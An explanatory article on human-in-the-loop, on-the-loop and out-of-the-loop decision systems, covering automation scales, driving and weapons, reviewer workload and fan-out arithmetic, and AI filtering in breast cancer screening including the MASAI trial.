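# Human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop decision systems, and the shift to fully automated decisions

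## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop are three ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine. The terms come from control engineering, and people now apply them to hospital software, weapons and cars. In all these fields, software has taken over work that people used to do. It selects what a person sees, recommends a course of action, acts while a person watches, or acts alone. A common explanation is that people cannot handle the volume of information or respond to it quickly enough.

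Suppose software reads chest X-rays and drafts a report on whether each one is normal. The hospital could require a radiologist to sign every report before it is released. If she is ill that day, the reports wait. The hospital could instead let the software release each report after an hour unless a radiologist watching the queue stops it. If she is ill, the reports go out anyway. Or the software could release the reports at once, with nobody looking at the individual images, though a doctor might check a sample at the end of the month.

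A person is in the loop when the system cannot act on a case until that person decides or approves, as when a radiologist must sign each report. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, as when a radiologist watches the queue. People are out of the loop when the system decides and acts on individual cases without a person's approval or live supervision, as when reports go out with no radiologist signing or watching.

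What separates the signature from the veto is what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build their definitions on this point. A person in the loop is a "gate", because no output can occur without her contribution. A person on the loop is a "switch", because the process runs by default and she can only divert it. The definition is deliberately indifferent to quality. A radiologist who signs every report without opening the image is still in the loop, since her signature is still necessary, but she is not overseeing anything. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequate checking, makes this more than a theoretical worry.)

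Writers disagree about what to call the doctor who samples old reports. Under the definitions above she is out of the loop, because she cannot stop any single report. Baum and Laux would put her on the loop in an "asynchronous" form, since what she finds can change how the software handles later cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Delay alone does not reduce a reviewer's power. If the hospital held all its reports until a weekly review, the reviewer could still stop each one before it took effect, just as someone watching the queue live could.

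Engineers choose between the arrangements partly based on the pace of the task. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend a human in the loop for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend a human on the loop where a person may be too slow to approve every action, and a human out of the loop where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

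### The control loop

The "loop" was originally a feedback loop in a machine. A sensor measures the machine's state, a controller compares the measurement with a goal and picks a correction, and an actuator carries it out. The sensor then measures the new state, and the cycle repeats. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, trace the word to this idea in control theory. One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" they found is in a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, which describes a computer directing aircraft without the air traffic controller.

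Work on undersea robots in the late 1970s included control loops with and without a person. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a remote-controlled arm that an operator could either move by hand or program. In manual control, the operator moved a master arm, the remote arm copied it, and the operator felt the resistance the remote arm met. The loop ran through a person because the operator both received the feedback and made the corrections.

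The operator could also store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned the nut again. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free and the routine ended. The computer now closed the loop on its own, while the operator watched and could take over by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. Thomas Sheridan, one of the engineers behind this work, called the arrangement supervisory control.

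Most tasks contain several loops. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three, one inside another. The innermost loop is steering and speed, which the driver corrects within milliseconds to seconds. The middle loop is manoeuvres such as lane changes, over seconds to minutes, and the outermost is the choice of route, over minutes to hours. A person can leave steering and speed to the car and still choose the destination, so "the driver is in the loop" means little unless the loop is specified.

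### The ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from the same undersea research. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers might share the remote control of underwater vehicles, set out ten levels in a table that ran over three pages. Later writers mostly use a shortened version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases the short version and adds the person's position relative to the loop.

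| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop: **approval becomes veto** |
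| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop: **veto disappears** |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

The levels are numbered evenly, but two of the steps between them are larger than the others. The first is from level 5 to level 6. An operator who says nothing blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. Baum and Laux criticise the scale for treating this change as just another increment. The second is from level 6 to level 7, where the person loses the power to stop a given action. From there on, the levels differ mainly in how much the person is told.

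The scale doesn't specify how long the veto period at level 6 lasts, so a system that gives someone an hour to stop an X-ray report and one that gives a few seconds to stop a missile are both level 6. The last column applies to single actions. Someone who watches a level 7 system live and can switch it off can't stop an action it has already taken, but is still on the loop for the ones that follow.

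### Four functions

A system is rarely automated to the same degree throughout, so a single number can also be misleading. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Breast cancer screening can automate much of the analysis early in the sequence and leave the later choice of action to a radiologist. In the version Baum and Laux describe, software scans the mammograms and flags likely abnormalities. A radiologist then looks at the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. The undersea arm had the opposite profile. The operator worked out what needed doing and chose the task, and the computer carried it out turn by turn.

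So a hospital can truthfully state that a doctor makes every decision even though software has shaped most of what the doctor knows. How much this matters depends on whether the doctor could have reached the same judgement without the software. A radiologist can put the flags aside and read the image. Baum and Laux contrast this with a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display, where software draws tissue boundaries and risk zones over the field of view. The surgeon is plainly in the loop, because the operation cannot go on unless they act, but they could not see those boundaries without the display and have little to check them against. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing AI agents in less critical tasks, raises the same concern that a person needs judgement at least partly independent of a system in order to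 assess it.

### Cars and weapons

Carmakers and regulators use a different scale. SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels according to who performs each part of the driving. The standard does not refer to loops, so the last column of the table applies the definitions given above.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Position of the person |
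|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | In the loop |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | In the loop for one control, on the loop for the other |
| 2 Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | On the loop |
| 3 Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when alerted | Out of the loop until the alert |
| 4 High automation | System | System | System, in limited conditions | Out of the loop |
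| 5 Full automation | System | System | System, in all conditions a driver could manage | Out of the loop |

For the person in the driver's seat, the most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that person is driving up to level 2, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At level 3 the person stops driving but has to remain available. In SAE International's example, a traffic-jam feature encounters emergency crews diverting cars around a crash, the car issues a request to intervene, and the person becomes the driver again. Level 3 fits none of the three arrangements well, because nobody supervises the car before that request, but somebody has to be ready to take over.

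These levels describe the role designers expect a person to have. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. A feature's level is therefore not evidence of what people do while driving.

Even a car with a low automation level can make some decisions without a person. Automatic emergency braking is classed as level 0, or no driving automation, because it does not take over any part of the driving for a sustained period. But the car detects the obstacle, judges the danger, decides to brake and brakes, all faster than a driver could correct it, so the driver is out of the loop for that decision. Baum and Laux point out that the most a person can do is adjust the sensitivity beforehand, if the car allows it.

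US Air Force F-16s began receiving a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in 2014. The pilot flies and the system monitors, which reverses the usual roles. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts only after the point at which a pilot would have reacted. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots.

For weapons, the usual division has three parts and closely matches the X-ray example. Bonnie Docherty set it out in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation. With a human in the loop, a person must start the weapon's action (levels 1 to 5 on the ten-level scale). With a human on the loop, a person can abort it (level 6, or live supervision of a weapon that keeps firing). With humans out of the loop, the weapon acts without any human action (levels 7 to 10). The division covers only the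 attack, not how much software contributed to finding and ranking the targets that a person then approves. It is a separate question whether an approval or a veto gives people meaningful human control, which means enough understanding, time and power to be answerable for the weapon's actions.

### The case against the phrase

Some researchers would rather drop the metaphor for most systems now in use. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "the loop" conflates two meanings. When a colleague keeps someone in the loop, that person receives information but does not normally have to act on it. In a control loop, information flows from the sensors to the controller and instructions flow back to the actuators, so being part of the loop means affecting what happens. A company that advertises a "human in the loop" can therefore reassure people that someone has control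 when that person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing.

Wilson and colleagues also object that most decision systems contain no loop. Information reaches the system from many places, and the decision does not routinely go back to them. The X-ray example supports this, because a signed report does not return to the scanner and change the next measurement. Steering a car or guiding an underwater arm does involve a physical loop, and Wilson and colleagues accept the phrase for remote control of that kind. They also accept it for interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback repeatedly improves a model, but add that nobody designed those learning loops to provide oversight.

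The way specialists use the term supports part of the complaint. When Merat and colleagues brought together human-factors researchers from universities, carmakers and government bodies, the group found fundamental differences in how its members defined the loop. In the driving literature, some researchers call drivers out of the loop once they give up physical control, and others only once they stop paying attention. The "out-of-the-loop performance problem" is the slower and poorer performance of people who take over from automation they have only been watching, and the term mixes the two meanings.

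The objection is much weaker against the distinction behind the metaphor. Wilson and colleagues want designers to ask, among other things, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it and whether it needs a positive instruction first. Those are the switch and the gate in plainer terms. The phrase can still express this distinction if the speaker names the particular decision and means only what happens when the person does nothing. It doesn't show what the person sees, how long they have, or whether their intervention has any effect, which Wilson and colleagues want researchers to establish by observing people at work.

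## How information outruns the people who must decide

People can fall behind in two ways. Cases may arrive faster than the available staff can review them, or a single case may need an answer sooner than anyone could give one. More staff would help a hospital with 500 unread scans, but not a driver who has perhaps one second to react to a suddenly blocked lane.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) draw a similar distinction for military command in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. They list the volume of information and the tempo of operations as separate demands on an operator, either of which could limit what a networked force can do.

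### Load

The number of cases is the easier problem to calculate. A team's load is the work that arrives in an hour divided by the working time the team has in that hour:

load = (cases per hour × hours per review) ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose 60 X-ray reports arrive every hour and a radiologist needs two minutes to check each one. Each hour brings two hours of work, so she checks 30 reports and the other 30 join the backlog. After an eight-hour shift, 240 reports are waiting, enough to fill another shift.

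A second radiologist would bring the load down to 1, but that isn't enough either. Cases come in bursts, and radiologists can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for the next busy one. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait before a review begins is the review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). For two-minute reviews, the wait is 2 minutes at a load of 0.5, 18 minutes at 0.9 and 38 minutes at 0.95, and it grows without limit at 1. Work quality may drop before the load reaches 1. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

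An overloaded reviewer can also keep up by spending less time on each case. If the radiologist spends one minute on each report instead of two, her load falls from 2 to 1, and a manager who looks only at the backlog will see little wrong.

Hospitals can plan staffing with the same arithmetic. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* allots 1.5 hours of a radiologist's time to every hour of MRI scanner use, so two scanners running all day need three radiologists. Newer scanners finish each examination sooner, but each report takes as long to write as before, so a hospital that switches to faster scanners needs more radiologists.

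### One person, many machines

Robotics researchers use a related formula for how many machines one operator can supervise, a number they call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, build it from two measurements. One is how long an operator can leave a machine alone before its performance drops below a set threshold, and the other is how long the operator needs to bring it back up:

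fan-out = (time alone ÷ attention time) + 1

If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, an operator can attend to four others before the first needs attention again, which gives a fan-out of five.

This works only if the robots need help one after another. When two need it at once, one of them waits, and a robot whose trouble the operator hasn't noticed may wait much longer. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the attention time, because the machine is performing below standard during both:

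fan-out = (time alone ÷ (attention time + waiting time)) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the same operator can supervise three robots instead of five.

To find out what caused the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised that they needed attention. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough.

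Neither formula has been a reliable guide to the best team size. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, gave 12 people eight minutes to use two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. The number of objects they collected rose as the team grew to six robots, then levelled off. With six or eight robots, they also left more robots in the maze when time ran out. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

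The uncorrected formula gave different answers depending on the team size used for the measurements. People with only two robots kept interfering with them, which shortened the measured time that the robots ran alone. When the formula included waiting time, its answers agreed with one another but were too low. How long a robot runs alone evidently depends partly on how busy its operator is, so a measurement taken with two robots is a poor basis for deciding whether one person can manage eight.

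Engineers still plan with these estimates. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for controlling drone fleets, used a version of fan-out to choose its fleet sizes. In pilot trials, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for between 5 seconds (a take-off) and 51 seconds (a new route). *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person overseeing ten robots in training would be busy between 9% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. This estimate is extrapolated from trials with a single robot, and it is an average, so it doesn't show how many robots might need help at once.

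Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a much higher ratio of machines to people. It has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 per assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. If a request took 30 seconds to answer, the simple formula would require each car to run for 21 minutes between requests. Waymo did not disclose how often its cars send requests. The ratio is plausible because the assistants don't watch the cars. A car sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, usually gets advice within seconds, and can reject it.

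Simultaneous requests are still a problem. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles past roadworks while handling one to four requests at a time. With four requests, vehicles went unattended longest on average, and the differences between operators were largest.

### Scans per radiologist

At the Mayo Clinic, each radiologist reading CT and MRI scans had to interpret 2.9 images per minute of the working day in 1999 and 16.1 in 2010, according to *The effects of changes in utilization* (2015). The time available for each image fell from about 21 seconds to less than 4.

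An image in these figures is one slice of a scan, and a radiologist may scroll through hundreds of slices to reach one judgement. AuntMinnie's *Complexity of radiology exams has skyrocketed* reports that CT examinations at one Swedish centre rose by 87% between 2009 and 2022 while CT images rose by 459%. The average examination therefore contained about three times as many images by 2022, though it didn't necessarily take three times the work. Tomas Bjerner, who presented the figures, welcomed the extra images because they reveal more disease, but said they also turn up more incidental findings, which add to the workload.

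A better measure of workload weights each scan by the effort it takes. Lamberts, Kasalak and colleagues (2025) used one in *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* to study urgent head and neck scans on evening and night shifts at a Dutch university hospital. The weighted workload rose by 130% between 2009 and 2023, while the number of staff per shift stayed the same. Lamberts and colleagues could not reconstruct how many minutes the work took, and the effect of the rise depends on how busy staff were in 2009. Staff who were busy 30% of the time would be busy 69% of the time after the rise and could probably cope, but those who were already busy half the time would have 15% more work than they had time for and could never catch up.

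Figures from the United States are less alarming on average. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports an analysis of 46 million examinations at about 170 sites. Between 2018 and early 2024, the number of examinations rose by about 31% and the number of working radiologists by nearly 24%. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end, but this average conceals large changes in individual workloads. One quarter of the radiologists went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9, while another quarter dropped from nearly 79 to 54.

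Patients also waited longer. AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase* reports that for outpatients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, the mean time from scan to interpretation rose from 0.091 days (a little over two hours) in 2014 to 0.193 days (more than four and a half hours) in 2023. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that the wait grew by another third in 2024, and that the researchers suggested radiologists may be working at or near maximum capacity. Steady daily output and longer waits are what one would expect if radiologists were already at their limit, though the output and delay figures come from different sets of patients.

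A heavy workload can change people's decisions as well as delay them. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* found that emergency doctors with more patients were less likely to order most kinds of scan, after allowing for the patients' age, complaint and urgency. This finding alone does not show whether those patients missed scans they needed.

The link between workload and mistakes is less certain. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a study in which 15 of 49 diagnostic errors occurred when the workload was below normal. We can't blame overload for the other 34 without knowing how often radiologists' workload was above normal.

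Prescribing software also adds to the flow of information by warning doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses. In a review of earlier studies, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of overload, though it is often taken as one. A doctor may reject a warning because she has no time to think about it or because it is irrelevant to the patient, and the rate includes both.

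### Drone video and the Uruzgan strike

US Air Force drones collected about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007, according to Christopher Drew's *Military Is Awash in Data From Drones* (The New York Times, 2010). About 105 analysts working 2,000 hours a year could have watched all of it once, but it is harder to notice what matters, connect it with other reports and tell the right person in time. The Pentagon later turned to software for part of this work under Project Maven.

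On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had been following the vehicles by video and reporting to special forces on the ground. A US military inquiry under Major General Timothy McHale criticised the crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting. Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel wrote in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (The New York Times, 2011) that Army and Air Force officials also saw information overload as an underlying cause. The crew had been trying to watch the video while keeping up with dozens of text and radio exchanges.

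Overload is probably only part of the explanation. *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy*, David Cloud's account of the crew's recorded conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2011), describes how analysts watching the same video reported seeing children and the crew doubted them. The crucial information arrived in time, but people who expected to find fighters discounted it, and they might have done so even with half as many messages to read.

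### Seconds on the road

Drivers are usually short of time. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) analysed recordings from 100 cars over about a year. Glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in two seconds.

Drivers can give themselves more time to react by slowing down or leaving a bigger gap. Neither helps once a hazard appears too close. A car that can brake before its driver can react then has an advantage, however attentive the driver is.

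### Other reasons for removing people

Overload explains less about drones than it seems to. Military drones have usually needed several operators each, so operators did not start out with too many drones to control. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* links the effort to reverse that ratio to a military focus on streamlining operations, increasing automation and reducing manning. Crandall and Cummings likewise list lower costs first among the reasons for giving one person several robots. In such cases, operators are overloaded because they were given more machines to save staff.

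Radiology has a more genuine shortage, but people's choices have contributed to it. *Chapter Champions*, from the American College of Radiology (ACR), attributes much of the pressure to an ageing population and overuse of imaging, and also mentions a largely stagnant number of training places. The ACR complains elsewhere that Medicare responds to growing volume by paying less. A department with a load above 1 may be short of radiologists because nobody funded enough training places ten years earlier.

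Hiring more radiologists, the obvious remedy, may reduce the load less than the formula implies. The formula treats the number of arriving scans as fixed, but Lamberts and colleagues point out that doctors might request more scans if more radiologists were available to read them. Software that reads scans quickly could have the same effect.

Hospitals could also collect less data. The Dutch figures give this only limited support, since the share of CT scans that found nothing relevant stayed at about 65%, which gives no sign of growing overuse. Even those scans can be useful, for example by ruling out a stroke. Current research also tends to add work. *Rising Workloads in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a review of 416 imaging articles published in 2024, of which 56.5% were relevant to patient care. Nearly half of the relevant articles described something that would increase radiologists'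 workload, and 0.4%, or one article, described something that would reduce it.

Decisions can be made more slowly whenever a case can wait safely. *Reverse to Advance* proposes pausing only the robot that needs help while the others carry on, but does not test how much this would relieve the operator. A robot arm can stop where it is, but an aircraft can't, and Cummings and Mitchell note that waiting can be extremely hazardous even for an underwater vehicle that has surfaced to communicate.

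Some reasons to remove people from decisions apply even when their workload is light. In algorithmic trading, a firm that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't, even if there is only one trade to consider. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, operators cannot approve its actions, however many of them are free. And if software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person correcting it, there is reason to remove the person even if they have time to check every decision.

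| Reason for automating | Remedy that keeps a person deciding | When the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | More reviewers, or fewer cases | New capacity attracts new cases |
| Too little time for each case | Earlier warning, or a slower tempo | Events set the deadline, as in a crash |
| Staff shortage | More training places; a more even spread of work | Demand rises before the new staff qualify |
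| Cost | Accept the cost of review | Nobody is willing to pay |
| Competition in speed | An agreement that everyone will slow down | One competitor gains by breaking it |
| Jammed communications | A more robust link, or an order to wait or return | The machine cannot safely stop or turn back |
| Machine accuracy | A person who checks only the cases they can improve | Nobody can tell in advance which cases those are |

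### Which decisions suit removal

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, concludes that keeping humans out of the loop is most suitable for quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context, where a mistake does little harm. He says complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues need a person in or on the loop, and he would leave decisions that require high transparency to people. His conclusions are theoretical, and he did not measure how such systems perform.

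Of Ivanov's conditions, only speed and frequency relate to overload. The others concern how safely people can leave the decision to software. Filtering junk mail meets all the conditions. Urgent brain scans at night are arriving in growing numbers, but they vary a great deal and a missed bleed can kill, so the rising workload is a good reason to help the radiologist rather than remove her from the decision.

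*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give software in computer security: the consequences of an action, whether someone can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed the system is to attackers. Again, only urgency concerns the limits of human speed. Reversibility is a useful addition to Ivanov's list. A user can recover an email that a filter wrongly blocked, so the mistake does little harm even if nobody checks the filter for a week.

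The F-16's ground-collision system fits Ivanov's conditions poorly, because it acts rarely and an error could destroy the aircraft. It is still a good candidate for full automation, because it acts only when the pilot has run out of time and the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. A deadline that short can justify automation even when the stakes are high. A backlog is a weaker reason to automate, since people can often add staff, send fewer cases or let less urgent ones wait.

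## When software selects what a person sees

The first task people usually hand over to software is selection. The software goes through the incoming material and shows some of it to a person, who then decides as before. This is roughly level 3 on the ten-level scale. The person is in the loop for everything the software shows them, but often nobody decides about the rest. If a hospital shows a radiologist only the X-rays that software has flagged, the radiologist is out of the loop for patients with unflagged X-rays, which count as normal unless someone happens to open them.

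How much a missed case matters depends on what happens to the items the software doesn't select for a person to see. A junk-mail filter moves them out of sight. Other software leaves everything in view and either marks the parts that look suspicious or gives low-scoring items less attention, such as one reader instead of two. Breast screening has used both of these last two designs, and in each a person still looks at every image.

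### From score to screen

A filter usually works in four steps. First, the software scores each item for how likely it is to be what the user is looking for. Transpara, a program that reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast), for example, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Second, the software compares each score with a threshold and treats items above it differently from those below. Third, it ranks the items, usually with the highest scores first. Finally, it displays them, perhaps with a box around the suspicious area.

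The last two steps can matter as much as the threshold. An analyst with a ranked list of 200 items and time for 50 never sees the other 150, so the ranking creates a second threshold that nobody chose. The display determines what the analyst can check. If it shows a box around a building but not the date of the photograph, the analyst cannot tell that the photograph is seven years old.

People set the threshold before the first case arrives, by deciding how much money and staff time to spend. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial of extra MRI scans. Researchers offered a place to women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists but whose software scores were in the top 6.9%. They could not offer MRI to everyone because it is expensive and qualified staff are scarce. Setting the threshold as a percentage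 keeps the workload predictable but means the level of risk that qualifies for a scan can change over time, while a fixed score keeps that level steady but lets the workload vary.

A threshold can also override the people who use the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any mammogram above a preset score went to a panel of radiologists for discussion, even if neither of the two radiologists who had read it thought that necessary.

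The manufacturer also influences what a person sees, because it determines what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital that gives extra attention to examinations scoring 10 could therefore change which women receive it just by installing an update.

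### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose software checks the mammograms of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. It flags 90% of the women with cancer (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy women unflagged (its specificity).

- Cancers flagged: 60 × 0.9 = 54
- Cancers missed: 60 − 54 = 6
- Healthy women flagged: 9,940 × 0.1 = 994
- Share of flags that are right: 54 ÷ (54 + 994) = about 5%

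About 19 of every 20 flags from software that is "90% accurate" are therefore wrong, because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 166 to 1. Even a small error rate among the healthy women produces far more flags than a high success rate among the women with cancer. In a clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients had cancer, 69% of the same software's flags would be right.

The filter would still save a lot of work. At two minutes per image, a radiologist would need about 333 hours to read all 10,000 images and about 35 hours to read the 1,048 flagged ones. But nobody would look at the six missed cancers, and the hospital would struggle to find them among the 8,952 unflagged images. A random sample of 500 unflagged images would have only about a 29% chance of including even one of the six. The radiologist sees the false flags every day, however, so users can easily get the impression that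 a filter's main fault is flagging too much.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the table below, the 90% row repeats the example, and the other rows use invented but plausible figures for the same software.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 3 | 1,988 | 2.8% |
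| **Middle** | **90%** | **90%** | **6** | **994** | **5.2%** |
| High | 80% | 97% | 12 | 298 | 13.9% |
| Very high | 60% | 99% | 24 | 99 | 26.7% |

Each step towards a lower threshold finds fewer additional cancers and adds more false flags for each one. Going from very high to high finds 12 more cancers and adds about 17 false flags for each. Going from high to middle adds 116 for each extra cancer, and going from middle to low adds 331. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what follows a flag. Finding one more cancer may justify 300 second looks, but probably not 300 biopsies.

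### Early computer-aided detection

Radiologists have already used one version of this technology, with disappointing results. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The radiologist read the mammogram, then switched on the computer's marks and looked again at those places. Medicare soon paid extra for computer-aided detection, and it spread to most screening mammograms in the United States.

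Fenton, Taplin and colleagues compared screening results before and after seven US facilities adopted computer-aided detection in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007). Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. For every 10,000 women screened, that is roughly 300 more false alarms and, at best, half an additional cancer detected.

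Those radiologists were new to the system, and most mammograms were still on film, so the results might have improved with practice and better images. The false alarms did improve, but detection didn't. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software, and specificity was also almost the same.

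One possible reason is that cancer was rare, at four or five cases in every 1,000 examinations, so nearly all the marks were false. A radiologist who dismisses hundreds of false marks may also dismiss a correct one. Neither study tested this explanation directly. A more certain drawback is that the software saved no reading time, because radiologists still had to read every image and then check the marks.

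### The MASAI trial

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which catches more cancers but doubles the work. The two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader* gives a detection rate of about 70% to 72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

Researchers in Sweden tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram first. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, much as the older systems had.

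The figures on workload and on cancers found at screening come from the researchers' earlier analyses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rest.

| Outcome | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
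| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | **44% lower** | – |

One radiologist still read every image, so the workload could not have fallen by more than 50%. A 44% cut implies that about 12 in every 100 examinations went to two readers. In the load formula, the same cut would lower a department's impossible load of 1.6 to about 0.9, provided each reading took as long as before.

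Screening with the software found cancer in more women without recalling large numbers of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the software group and 2.0% in the control group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. About 28% of recalled women in the software group had cancer, compared with 5% in the worked example, because radiologists had already rejected most of the false flags.

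Interval cancers are the best evidence on what the filter missed. These are cancers that screening does not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers decided beforehand that the software would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower in the software group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met that standard. It does not show that the software reduced interval cancers, although a summary on the cancer news site ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction.

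The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, that screening found. It therefore rises when radiologists find more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With the software, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. For roughly every seven extra cancers found, one fewer appeared before the next screening. The other six might have grown and surfaced later, in which case early treatment could help, or they might never have caused trouble.

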